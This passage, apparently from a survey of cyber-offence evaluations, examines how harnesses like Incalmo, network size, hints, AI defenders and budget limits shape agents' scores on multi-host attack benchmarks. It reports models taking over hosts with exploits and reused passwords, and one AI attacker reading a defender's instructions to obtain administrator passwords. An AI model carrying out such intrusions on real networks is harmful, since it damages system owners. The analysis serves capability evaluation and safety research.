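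The first bracket is what the small model gains from Incalmo, and the second is the large model's advantage in the shell. If the large model is at least as good as the small one in the shell, the comparison may understate the small model's gain but cannot overstate it.

With Incalmo, Claude Haiku 3.5 copied all 25 files in the chain-shaped network, while the larger Claude Sonnet 3.5 copied one file without it. Anthropic states in its summary of the research that Sonnet 3.5 was the only model tested that copied any file without Incalmo, so Incalmo must have raised Haiku's total from 0 to 25.

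Singer and colleagues also ran Caldera, an open-source program with over 1,000 ready-made attack actions and no language model, and it made little progress under any of the strategies they tried. This suggests that the language model contributes something, but Caldera's actions differ from Incalmo's. A more informative test would let a simple rule choose among Incalmo's own five tasks, for example by scanning every network it can reach and moving to every host it can. If the rule succeeded in most networks, MHBench would require little planning skill from the model.

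### Removing parts of Incalmo

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much the results depend on it. Singer and colleagues reported three ablations, each changing how much of the work the model had to do.

In one experiment, the researchers replaced Incalmo's five tasks with 19 predefined lower-level actions, such as reading a file or running a particular exploit. The models could still consult the record of the network, but none of them acquired any assets in any of the ten networks. The researchers conclude that the higher level of the tasks is an important reason for Incalmo's success.

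Models did even worse with the 19 actions than with an ordinary shell. Claude Sonnet 3.7 partly succeeded in the chain-shaped network with shell commands but failed there with the 19 actions. These actions replaced the five tasks but did not let the models write their own commands, so some of the drop may be due to an awkward set of actions rather than to their lower level.

Another ablation kept the five tasks but stopped the model from consulting the network record and the list of possible routes. Models then succeeded in one to five fewer networks. The fixed programs could still use both services, so this ablation measures only what the model gains by consulting them directly. Removing the services would probably reduce success further, because the program that moves between hosts relies on them to find a suitable weakness.

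The paper's example for this ablation is flawed because it compares different models. GPT-4o mini succeeded in three networks without the services, and GPT-4o succeeded in eight with them, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the services. One of the model names may be a mistake, but the difference of five networks is also the top of the reported range, which makes the upper figure less certain.

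The earlier version tested GPT-4o mini with and without the services, and reported partial success in all ten networks with them and in two without them. That cannot be right either, because the same version reported that every model failed in one of the ten networks. The services seem to help, but how much is uncertain.

The last ablation replaced the fixed programs with language models. In the earlier version, Claude Sonnet 3.5 planned the attack, and other copies of it worked out how to carry out each task. This failed in all three networks tested. The results were better when the researchers replaced only one program at a time. With a model handling movement between hosts and fixed programs handling everything else, the system partly succeeded in all three.

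Small failure rates compound over a long attack, which helps explain the difference. If a hypothetical attack needed 20 tasks and each one worked 90% of the time, the whole attack would succeed in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of attempts without retries. Fixed programs that almost always work avoid this problem.

The researchers also limited each model-driven task to 10 interactions, partly because these trials could cost up to $30 each. The failure in all three networks is therefore evidence about one older model under a tight limit, and newer models might do better.

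### Does Incalmo reveal a skill or supply it?

One interpretation is that the models could already plan an attack, but poor tools hid this ability. The shell harness logs partly support this. In the earlier version, Singer and colleagues examined two networks closely and found mistakes in 6% to 41% of the relevant commands, depending on the model and network. A single mistake could spoil a sound plan. A model might choose the right host to scan but use the wrong settings, miss the weakness and give up on the host. Incalmo largely eliminates such mistakes.

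The failures that remained with Incalmo were also often failures of planning, so the model's decisions still affected the results. In one 40-host network, the attacker had to scan from outside and later scan again from inside. Every model in the earlier experiments failed there, and even the best ones never ran the second scan. In other networks, models reached one goal and stopped, although they could have queried Incalmo for further routes.

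However, the same logs contain evidence against this interpretation. Between 47% and 90% of all commands in the shell harness were unrelated to the reference solution, and the researchers checked that these commands weren't part of another valid route. A model that spends about half its commands or more on irrelevant work has a problem with planning as well as execution.

Singer and colleagues blame models' failures on the huge number of possible shell commands, which gives a model many ways to go wrong. If they are right, Incalmo's short list of tasks reduces the planning the model has to do, because the model can't waste time on methods that aren't on the list. The service that works out possible routes to a host reduces it further.

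The other interpretation is that Incalmo supplies the skill that the test is supposed to measure. The exploit library is the main reason to take this seriously. In the earlier version, the researchers wrote nine exploits by hand and described them as sufficient for MHBench. They limited the library to weaknesses in the benchmark, partly to reduce the risk of misuse. An agent in the shell had no such selection and had to find a suitable method among all the tools on its machine. Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers built some of the tooling "specifically with these research scenarios in mind" and says real networks would require new tools.

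This can be true even if Incalmo can handle unforeseen scenarios, as Singer and colleagues claim, because they define these as new network layouts and attack paths that involve known vulnerabilities. The 30 networks generated by an algorithm support the claim about new layouts, since the model had to find its way through each one, but they don't show that Incalmo can deal with a weakness missing from its library. The researchers say that Incalmo currently fails in that situation unless someone adds an exploit or a language model manages to write one.

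The library can't explain the whole result, because the models acquired nothing when they were given the 19 lower-level actions. Those actions came from the same collection that Incalmo's programs use, and they included the exploits. The models also needed a way to combine the actions reliably. A further test could give the shell agent the same exploits, with instructions, and let it write other commands too. If its score rose from 3 networks to about 37, the library would be the main cause of Incalmo's advantage. If the score stayed low, the five tasks and the shared record would explain more of it.

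The evidence so far suggests that the two scores measure different abilities. Claude Sonnet 4 had 37 successes when it chose targets and ordered tasks with reliable programs for every step, but only 3 when it had to both plan and execute the attack in a simple harness. For estimating risk, the higher score is relevant to attackers with specialists to build and maintain such programs, and the lower score to attackers who connect a model to a standard machine. Incalmo's public code makes it easier for the second group to join the first, but they would still need exploits for the real target.

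### When the model and the harness change together

Incalmo's main comparison keeps the model fixed and changes the harness. Many published rankings change both. A simple formula shows the problem:

S(m, h) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m, h)

Here μ is the average score, α is the effect of the model and β is the effect of the harness. The last term, γ, describes how well a particular model suits a particular harness, and it can be large. In the Cybench experiments, a fuller terminal helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hurt GPT-4o. If two systems differ in both model and harness, the gap between their scores combines all three effects, and no calculation can separate them afterwards.

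*AgentCyberRange* pairs most models with their developers' own harnesses, but gives all six systems the same attack tools and step limit. GPT-5.5 with Codex achieved an average success rate of 31.7% on attacks inside a network, compared with 15.0% for Opus 4.7 with Claude Code. On web applications, they were almost level, at 16.1% and 14.6%. A harness that gave the same advantage on both kinds of task could not explain both gaps. But the larger gap inside networks could arise because either Codex or GPT-5.5 is particularly good at managing long attacks.

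One study gives some idea of how much the harness can affect a score. Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026), in *Baselines Before Architecture*, ran GPT-5 in three general coding harnesses on 104 web-application tasks, with the same tools, scoring rule and limit of $0.75 per task. In the first pass, GPT-5 solved 70 tasks in Codex, 57 in OpenCode and 58 in Pi. Codex's lead of 12 or 13 percentage points over the other two is unlikely to be due to chance, according to the researchers' statistical tests.

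A second pass gave 70, 54 and 46. Codex led both times, although Pi's result fell by 12 tasks with no change to its set-up. Codex also cost about 2.3 times as much per pass as the other two, and it may have succeeded partly because it let the model do more work on each task. OpenAI develops both Codex and GPT-5, and in *AgentCyberRange* GPT-5.5 was also paired with its developer's harness. The tasks were different, so one can't subtract 12 points from GPT-5.5's 17-point lead over Opus 4.7, but that lead is small enough that one can't rule out a substantial contribution from the harness.

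The three models that shared Claude Code in *AgentCyberRange* are easier to compare. Over three attempts, Opus 4.7 averaged 15.0% on attacks inside a network, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 12.2% and GLM-5.1 11.4%. In the single-attempt results, GLM-5.1 came first at 17.1%, and Opus 4.7 scored 12.2%. The differences are too small and unstable to rank the models.

Other evaluators avoid commercial harnesses altogether. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a general test of agents, uses its own simple harness with no special instructions for any model. *Claw-Eval* argues that a score from a commercial harness partly measures the harness, and can't be reproduced once the developer updates that harness. To check whether their own harness favoured Claude, the researchers counted how often it rejected a model's tool requests as invalid. It rejected 3.3% of requests across 14 models, and three models from other developers had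 lower rates than Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the request format probably isn't biased towards Claude. A prompt could still suit one model better than another without causing rejections.

Tests of network attacks can also use a shared harness. *RangeFactory* gave all four of its models the same task prompt, attack tools and budget. *CyberPersistBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can keep their access to computers after breaking in, ran five models in Inspect's standard agent loop. On 65 multi-host tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 19 and GLM-5.2 completed 18. The totals are nearly equal, but the two models did well on networks of different shapes. Since the harness was the same, this difference comes from the models or from how well each suits that loop.

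Models tested in the same harness might rank differently in another one. *SABER* (2026), a test of how safely coding agents work on software projects, examined this with 13 models, 100 tasks and three harnesses. The models' ranking by safe outcomes stayed similar across harnesses, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. The share of tasks that models failed for lack of ability changed much more, from 11% in one harness to 21% and 22% in the others. For that kind of work, rankings seem to carry over between harnesses better than scores do. It is an open question whether the same holds for multi-host attacks, where a model may depend more on its harness.

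To measure the harness's effect, evaluators have to run several harnesses with the same model. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) ran five open-source penetration-testing frameworks with Gemini 3 Pro on the same 50 web vulnerabilities. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) report that the combination of framework and model changed results by up to 2.6 times in contests where agents attack and defend at the same time. This figure doesn't separate the framework's effect from the model's.

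CAIBench comes from researchers at Alias Robotics, which develops the CAI framework and has an interest in showing that frameworks matter. The company's later study, *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026), compares CAI with two rival harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, so an independent replication is especially desirable. The study gives the exact versions of both rivals, so others could attempt one.

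The best design tests every model with every harness. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered records, pairs nine models with five harnesses to give 45 systems. Researchers can then estimate the average effect of each model and harness and, if they repeat the trials, how much better or worse each pair performs than those two effects would imply.

Cost is the main obstacle to testing every combination of model and tools on network attacks, so Singer and colleagues tested only some of theirs. A grid of two models and two harnesses would be much cheaper. For example, running GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in both a neutral harness and Claude Code would show whether the harness affects which model scores higher.

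| Comparison | Same model? | Same harness? | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RangeFactory*: four models with the same prompt and tools | No | Yes | The model, in that harness |
| *CyberPersistBench*: five models in Inspect's loop | No | Yes | The model, in that harness |
| Dhakal and colleagues: GPT-5 in Codex, OpenCode and Pi | Yes | No | The harness, for that model |
| *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*: five frameworks with Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | No | The harness, for that model |
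| Singer and colleagues: Sonnet 4 with Incalmo and with a shell | Yes | No | The harness as a whole, but not the five tasks alone |
| Singer and colleagues: small models with Incalmo, large models without it | No | No | Neither |
| *AgentCyberRange*: GPT-5.5 in Codex, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | No | No | Neither |
| *InfoOrgBench*: nine models in each of five harnesses | Every combination | Every combination | Both |

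### Do newer models still gain from specialised tools?

The models in the Incalmo experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and later models depend less on custom tools. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models could carry out multistage attacks on networks with dozens of hosts using only standard, open-source tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on "a minority of the networks" without the custom toolkit that earlier models had needed, according to the passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026).

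This is progress, but not a sharp break with earlier models. Sonnet 4 had already acquired an asset in 3 of 40 networks from a shell, so the size of the change depends partly on how many networks are in Sonnet 4.5's minority and what counts as success. Sonnet 4.5 still failed on most of the networks without the toolkit. Specialised tools would probably still have helped it, given how many of these networks the older Sonnet 4 could handle with Incalmo.

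Dhakal and colleagues compared harnesses on web applications. They then kept Codex as the harness and replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.2 and later GPT-5.5. Each newer model solved substantially more tasks, although Codex has no special features for security work. They also tried two versions of security instructions in the prompt, and neither improved GPT-5's score.

They also compared Codex with the published results of MAPTA and PentestGPT V2, two harnesses designed for penetration testing, using the closest matching models. The specialised harnesses still had an advantage in some comparisons and may also cost less to run. Because the researchers did not rerun those systems, differences in budget or set-up may account for part of the gap.

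Dhakal and colleagues also found that repeated runs of a plain coding agent could match or exceed the scores of some specialised systems. The comparison favours the plain agent if it counts every task solved in any of several runs while the specialised system had only one. Even so, it shows that a general harness can achieve some of what a specialised one does when given repeated attempts.

The behaviour of agents in *AgentCyberRange* supports the same conclusion. The agents had a full set of attack tools with instructions, but they mostly used a general programming language and a basic program for sending web requests. GPT-5.5 failed in one attempt on a vulnerable service when it used a standard exploitation tool, but in another attempt it wrote its own exploit and took over the host. A model that can write its own exploits doesn't always need a library like Incalmo's. But GPT-5.5 succeeded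 in only one of the two attempts described, so a fixed program that works every time would still have helped.

Research on coding agents offers more data, though it is less directly relevant. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, finds that GPT-4o's published scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% across harnesses, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. This suggests that stronger models depend less on the harness, although the Opus range combines two versions of the model and the scores come from different groups. The survey also finds that more complex harnesses aren't reliably better, so the number of special features is a poor guide to how much a harness improves scores.

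For some newer agents, the harness affects token use more than success rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that changing the harness moved a model's success rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was clearly distinguishable from chance. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each harness also tended to fail in its own way, whichever model it ran. OpenCode, for example, often used up its time on turns that took no action. An inefficient harness could therefore lower the score in a test with a strict token or time limit, even if the model could finish the task.

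These results come from coding tasks and single web applications, and they may not hold for an attack on 50 hosts. Such an attack has many more steps at which an unreliable command can do damage, and the agent has to keep track of more information. Incalmo's fixed programs and shared record help with both problems, so their advantage may last longer on large networks than on single applications.

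A direct test would run a new model on the same networks with and without Incalmo, then compare its gain with Sonnet 4's gain of 34 networks. But a smaller gain would not necessarily mean that specialised tools had become less useful, because a model that succeeded in 30 of MHBench's 40 networks from a shell could gain at most 10 from Incalmo. To measure how much the tools still add, researchers would need harder networks, on which the model fails more often without help.

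## How do the size, realism and defences of the test network change the result?

Builders can make a test network harder by lengthening the route to the goal, adding hosts that lead nowhere, giving the agent less information, choosing weaknesses that are harder to find, or adding a defender. Some of these choices matter much more than others. In *RangeFactory*, adding about 43 irrelevant machines lowered the best model's success rate by about 11 percentage points, while withholding the list of vulnerable services, their known flaws and the passwords needed lowered it by about 36 points. The number of hosts alone is therefore a poor guide to a benchmark's difficulty.

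### The length of the attack

Every range in *RangeFactory* has a route through three vulnerable hosts, with an objective on each. The verifier records how many objectives a run reaches in order, so evaluators can compare success after one, two and three hosts within the same runs. The entry point is the same in each comparison, so it can't explain why fewer runs reach the third host.

Kimi-K3, the best of the four models, reached the first objective in 73.8% of runs, the second in 64.2% and the third in 55.7%. GPT-5.6-Luna, the weakest, reached the first in 44.3% and the third in 23.5%. Among runs that reached the first objective, the share that completed the attack ranged from 53.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna to 75.5% for Kimi-K3.

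A longer route widens the gap between models. Let p be the chance of reaching the first objective and q the average chance of reaching each later one from the one before. Then:

P(all three objectives) = p × q²

On these results, q is about 0.87 for Kimi-K3 and 0.73 for GPT-5.6-Luna. If a range had ten further hosts after the first and q stayed the same, about 25% of the Kimi-K3 runs that got in would finish, compared with 4% for GPT-5.6-Luna. No one has tested whether q stays the same over that many hosts, but the calculation shows why a multi-host test can separate models that do similarly well on single hosts.

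For both models, q is higher than p, so in runs that got past the first host, the later hosts were no harder to take. Selection probably explains some of this, since a model is more likely to get past the entry point on a range whose flaws it can exploit. But agents had less of their 300 turns and one hour left when they reached the later hosts, so the budget may account for some of the failures there.

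Step counts are not comparable between ranges, because each builder decides what to count as a step. Of AISI's two private ranges, "The Last Ones" (the corporate network described earlier) has 32 steps and "Cooling Tower" (a simulated attack on an industrial control system) has 7. When AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model completed The Last Ones in some attempts but could not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network within that range, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

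Depth can also make a single application harder to attack. *AgentCyberRange* counted how many interactions an agent needs to get from an application's start page to each vulnerable page. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions away and 11% of those six interactions away. The researchers conclude that agents often explore only pages near the start. However, the vulnerabilities differ at each depth, so the deeper ones could also be harder to exploit once an agent reaches them.

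### Hosts that lead nowhere

*RangeFactory* also has the best evidence on network size, because it places the same attack chain in four networks that differ only in their background machines. The table gives the share of runs that completed the attack and the median time per run.

| Model | About 7 visible machines | About 12 | About 31 | About 50 | Median minutes, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
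| Kimi-K3 | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.9% | 50.2% | 33.2 to 56.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1% | 42.8% | 39.4% | 36.0% | 34.4 to 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.9% | 37.6% | 34.1% | 30.6% | 35.7 to 63.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 29.0% | 25.8% | 22.5% | 19.2% | 19.0 to 35.0 |

Every model's success rate fell by about 10 percentage points from the smallest network to the largest. The median number of tool calls rose by 51–74%, and the median time by 71–84%. *RangeFactory* concludes that a larger network moderately affects final success but greatly increases the effort an agent spends exploring. Each model attempted each range only once, and a 3-point difference between neighbouring sizes is only about ten of the 287 attack chains. But all four models succeeded less often at each larger size, so the overall trend is unlikely to be due to chance.

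The same 10-point loss is proportionally larger for a weak model. Kimi-K3 lost about a sixth of its successes, while GPT-5.6-Luna lost about a third.

Network size could also have a larger effect when agents have less information. The researchers compared sizes only with the fullest task information, which included the services to attack, so agents had little reason to investigate other machines. An agent given only an entry address would have to work out which machines matter. The effect of size could be smaller if agents had more time. In the largest network, the median times for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were at or above the one-hour limit, so at least half of their runs seem to have used the full hour.

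Comparisons between unmatched networks are much harder to interpret. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on eight MHBench networks for up to 60 minutes each. The model captured every flag in the four small and medium-sized networks, but only 20 of 30 in one large network and 8 of 25 in another. The large networks also differ from the small ones in layout, weaknesses and the number of flags to collect within the hour, so the lower scores can't be attributed to the number of hosts alone.

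Irrelevant hosts test how well an agent chooses which machines to attack, a skill that matters in real attacks and can't be measured on a network where every host is vulnerable. In *AgentCyberRange*, where most hosts are decoys, agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness. An experienced tester would rank the machines by the services they expose, the passwords available for them and what access to each would make possible.

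### What the agent is told

The prompt can change the difficulty of a task without any change to the network. *AgentCyberRange* has three hint levels, which differ between its two kinds of task:

| Level | Web applications | Attacks inside a network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The application's address | The address of the entry point |
| 1 | Also which pages are vulnerable | Also a map of the network |
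| 2 | Also the type of each vulnerability | Also specific known flaws or details such as where to find a leaked password |

More concrete hints raised the Level 0 scores of GPT-5.5 with Codex from 16.1% to 33.0% on web tasks and from 31.7% to 46.3% inside a network. Reporting only the higher web figure would make the same system look twice as capable.

Comparing levels also helps show where the difficulty lies. On web applications, most agents did substantially better when told which pages were vulnerable, gaining up to 21.8 points. Also telling them the type of vulnerability helped less, and not consistently. Finding the right page was therefore a major obstacle, though GPT-5.5 still failed two thirds of the web tasks even with hints.

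Inside a network, a map gave several agents little help. They still had to work out which hosts the information applied to, get into a position to reach those hosts and carry out the steps in order. Results from *RangeFactory*, which has similar levels, show the same pattern. Kimi-K3 completed 15.4% of the ranges when it knew only the entry address and the objective, 20.1% with a map, and 55.7% when it also had the target services, their known flaws and any passwords it needed. GPT-5.6-Luna completed 4.5%, 6.6% and 23.5% under the same three conditions.

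The last level in *RangeFactory* adds several pieces of information at once, so its results can't show how much each one helped. Naming a public flaw may also help a model recall training data about it. A score at this level mainly measures whether an agent can exploit weaknesses that someone else has identified, while the score of an agent given only the entry address also depends on whether it can find them.

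The effect of information also depends on the length of the attack. In a further set of *RangeFactory* runs with Kimi-K3, 46.3% of the runs with the least information reached at least one objective, but only about a third of the runs that did so completed the attack, compared with about three quarters with the fullest information. After entering the network, an agent with little information still has to find the next target from each host, and any of these searches can fail.

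The right level depends on the purpose of the test. The lowest most closely resembles the position of an outsider who knows only a company's public address, while the highest is closer to that of an insider or an attacker who has already scanned the network with other software. Publishing results for two levels lets readers choose the one that fits their concern.

### Planted weaknesses and unplanned routes

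Most toolkits plant weaknesses that their builders already know, so the builders can easily verify success by comparing the agent's result with a known solution. They can also check that a weakness still works after being moved into a new network. *RangeFactory* inspected 150 of its accepted ranges and found that the planted flaw behaved like the original in 146.

The drawback is that the test covers only the flaws its builders thought to include, so an agent may get no credit for finding a different one. When agents in *AgentCyberRange* found flaws that were missing from the reference list, including the one in ComfyUI, the researchers had to confirm them by hand and kept them out of the main score.

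*AgentCyberRange* reduces this problem on web applications by mixing three kinds of vulnerability. Of the 110, 56 were already public, 18 were previously unknown and the researchers created the other 36. In WordPress, for example, they removed a safety check from a function in the administration area, so an agent must first get into that area and find the function. The researchers reported the unknown vulnerabilities to the developers before using them. In some cases they waited for a repair and then included the vulnerability as a publicly known one, but no one had published instructions for exploiting it, so a model would have less material to remember.

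The choice between software flaws and bad passwords also affects what a test measures. *RangeFactory* builds its ranges around publicly catalogued software flaws. In one commercial range used by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 gained control of 11 of the 13 hosts it discovered without exploiting any software flaw, using default passwords, reused passwords and ordinary administration tools. A model could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

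Weaknesses can also depend on one another, which a list of flaws does not show. One route in *AgentCyberRange* starts at a company's internal wiki. The agent has to take over the wiki, search it for a password to the company's code store, read the source code of another application there and find a new flaw in it. No agent completed this route without hints, and the specialised harness PentestGPT V2 failed too. Agents took over the wiki but did not search it systematically. A test with the same flaws on separate machines would have recorded the successful attack on the wiki but missed the failure that followed.

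A builder can also create a test network without planting a route to the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes such a network, a harder successor to "The Last Ones" with stronger security. Both OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do without them, not how the released versions behave.

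Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. It has separate Windows systems for corporate work, management and research, with a dedicated workstation for administrators and signed or encrypted internal traffic. The agent's goal was to recover a protected form of the research administrator's password. The scorer can check this however the agent obtained it, so a test's builders can verify a success without planting a route.

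Failures are harder to interpret when no one knows whether the network has an exploitable route. If AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's failures could have meant that it was too weak or that no route existed. The newer models succeeded, which showed that there was one. Builders who plant a route can run a solvability check before testing to confirm that it works.

An unplanned route can also come from a mistake in the range. Help Net Security reports that a faulty router setting in Zero Energy let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing hosts. The models had no passwords for the company's Windows systems, but they started from a better position than AISI intended. The result is therefore stronger evidence that they can take over a hardened network from the inside than that they can break into one from outside.

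### Adding a defender

AISI cautions that "The Last Ones" and Cooling Tower are easier targets than many real networks. They have no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalties for actions that would raise a security alert. An agent can scan every machine, guess passwords repeatedly and retry a failed attack as often as its budget allows. A model that works this way gets the same score as one that completes the same steps quietly.

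Zero Energy removes only part of this advantage. It has endpoint protection, software that watches individual computers for malicious activity, but no person or AI system responds to an intrusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, who says the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Haigh also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Both points can be true because a company can have strong security settings without a team that would notice an attack, or the reverse.

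Some ranges in *AgentCyberRange* include antivirus software, honeypots (decoy systems that raise an alarm when touched) or a simulated defender that reacts to noisy scans and repeated failed logins. Some hosts also restart occasionally, so an agent has to keep a way back in. When antivirus software removed one of their files, agents could alter it and quickly regain access. They were much worse at staying unnoticed, repeatedly triggering honeypots and leaving warnings in the logs. However, the researchers did not run the same ranges without the defences, so we can't tell how much the defences lowered the score.

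Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues made that comparison, using language models as defenders. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. On two MHBench networks, they tried a defender on one host, a separate defender on every host, and a single defender with full control of all the hosts. The table shows the flags the attacker captured when Opus 4.6 was also defending.

| Network | No defender | Defender on one host | Defender on every host | One central defender |
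|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hosts | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 hosts | 20 of 30 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the host | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

According to the paper's introduction, the attacker's success rate fell from 100% to 0% on both networks, but the detailed results put the starting point for the larger network at 20 of 30. A defender on one host had little effect because the attacker could use a similar host instead. In the 6-host network, for example, it entered through a second web server with the same flaw.

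The defenders in the 30-host network achieved their zeros by blocking connections so broadly that every server became unreachable, and a real company could not work like that. The flag count can't distinguish this from good defence, because a defender who cuts off customers along with attackers still scores well. A fairer test would also check throughout the trial whether ordinary users could still reach the web servers and databases.

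The researchers then used two commercial ranges with security monitoring. On a company network of about 20 hosts, the attacker took over 11 hosts in just over 4 hours in its best session without a defender. When Opus 4.6 defended the network, the attacker took over 6 hosts in about 12 hours and still gained control of the company's Windows domain. The defender had changed the staff passwords but left the monitoring system on its default password. The attacker got into that system and found one of the new administrator passwords in its logs.

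Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe this as a 45% reduction in compromised hosts. That figure compares one defended session with the more successful of two undefended ones. The other undefended session ended with 6 compromised hosts, the same number as the defended session, after some workstations crashed. The reduction may therefore be due as much to variation between sessions as to the defender. The longer time is more suggestive of an effect, but it also comes from a single defended session with that model.

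On the second range, which imitates a healthcare provider and a government agency, the undefended attacker took over 16 hosts in about 48 hours over several sessions. With Opus 4.6 defending, it took over none before the researchers stopped the session after nearly 7 hours. The shorter time does not fully explain the difference, because the attacker took over three hosts in about 4 hours in the first undefended session. The defender noticed the attack after 32 minutes and blocked the attacker's address within another 16.

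In a further trial, the researchers replaced the defender, Opus 4.6, with a smaller model, alias2-mini. It put its firewall rules on its own machine and monitored the wrong part of the network, but the attacker again took over no hosts. The researchers attribute this to protections already present in the range, such as strong passwords and limits on login attempts. The same protections may also explain much of the attacker's failure against Opus 4.6.

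On the commercial ranges, the defenders had a 30-minute head start, a full description of the network and administrator passwords for the hosts. The attacker was noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, and the researchers think their tests probably overestimate how well defenders detect an intruder. The team includes employees of Alias Robotics, which develops the CAI harness used in the tests, and of the company that supplied the commercial ranges, so both companies have an interest in the results.

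AI defenders could keep a range difficult as models improve, since better models would strengthen both sides. But this also makes scores harder to compare over time, because an attacker's score could fall against a better defender even if the attacker has improved. Evaluators could avoid this by keeping one version of the defender fixed for comparisons and adding newer versions as separate conditions.

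Adding a defender also creates new ways for the test set-up to go wrong. In one trial, both agents had access to the same management machine, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines. Without that change, a high score would have shown only that the attacker had found the defender's instructions.

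### Simple networks or realistic ones?

A simple network lets evaluators trace a change in the score to its cause. *RangeFactory* could measure the effect of background machines because it held the attack chain and prompt fixed. Simple networks are also cheaper to run, so evaluators can run more trials. But the attack routes in *RangeFactory* never branch and no one defends its networks, so its results on network size may not hold in a company where the attacker can choose among many routes and has to avoid detection.

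A realistic network can reveal failures that appear only when several difficulties occur together, as with the agents that took over the wiki but never searched it. Realistic ranges can also stay useful for longer. AISI expects ranges without defences to stop distinguishing between the most capable models, and "The Last Ones" could not have shown whether those models can get past the stronger controls in Zero Energy.

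However, realism makes the result harder to explain. Zero Energy differs from "The Last Ones" in its layout, security controls, goal and lack of a planted route, so if a model completed one and failed the other, readers couldn't tell which difference stopped it. Zero Energy is the more realistic range, but Help Net Security notes that it has no real users, cloud identity services or accumulated old systems, and that AISI turned off a Windows security feature because it worked poorly with the range's virtual machines. Old systems would probably make a real network easier to attack, while the security feature would make it harder, so readers can't simply adjust the result in one direction.

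The two approaches work best together. An evaluator can build a realistic network and then change one feature at a time, as *RangeFactory* does with simpler networks. AISI plans a comparison of this kind in future versions of Zero Energy, which will have one starting position outside the network and one inside, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. If a model succeeds from the inside and fails from the outside, the obstacle is getting in. Evaluators could measure the effect of defences in the same way, by running the range with and without endpoint protection, or a security team that responds to alerts.

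## How do token, turn and time limits change the result?

An agent that gets stuck will often keep trying until something stops it, so every test needs a rule for when an attempt ends. The rule affects the score, because an attempt that ends too early counts as a failure even if the agent was making progress. Many commonly used limits are now too low to show what recent models can do on cyber tasks.

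### Which attempts each limit ends

Without a limit, an evaluator would spend most of the budget on failed attempts. In a joint exercise by government institutes from several countries, failed attempts at CTF tasks typically took 3 to 15 times as long as successful ones (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

An evaluator can limit tokens, turns (cycles of the agent loop, which some researchers call steps), time or money. Each limit ends different attempts early, and when an attempt reaches a limit depends partly on things other than the model.

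| Limit | Attempts it tends to end early | What can change the result while the model stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Those with long outputs or a large memory | How the harness trims the memory and how the evaluator counts tokens |
| Turns | Those with many small actions | How many commands the harness accepts in one turn |
| Time | Those with a slow model or slow scans | The provider's speed and the load on the server |
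| Money | Those with an expensive model | Price changes and discounts |

Models can do different amounts of work in the same time. On the internal networks in *AgentCyberRange*, GPT-5.5 with Codex used an average of 37.4 million tokens in 85 minutes, while GLM-5.1 with Claude Code used 17.8 million in 111 minutes. This assumes the paper's cost figures are in millions of tokens, as they appear to be. GPT-5.5 used almost three times as many tokens per minute, though some of that difference may be due to the companies that served the models.

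Token limits have a similar problem, because evaluators count tokens differently. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts everything the model reads and writes. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of agents outside cybersecurity, counts each written token as two tokens and each cached token (text the provider has already processed) as one tenth of a token. If a model reads 100,000 cached tokens and writes 1,000, the first method counts 101,000 tokens and the second counts 12,000. Limits also differ in what they apply to. The 45,000-token figure in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) covers a single call to the model, and an attempt contains many calls.

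The available tools affect how many tokens an agent needs. When Seah and colleagues removed one tool for running programs, token use on a set of simpler CTF tasks rose 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. The agents usually found another way to run programs, but a token limit that was ample with the full set of tools could have been tight without that tool.

### Why a large budget needs compaction

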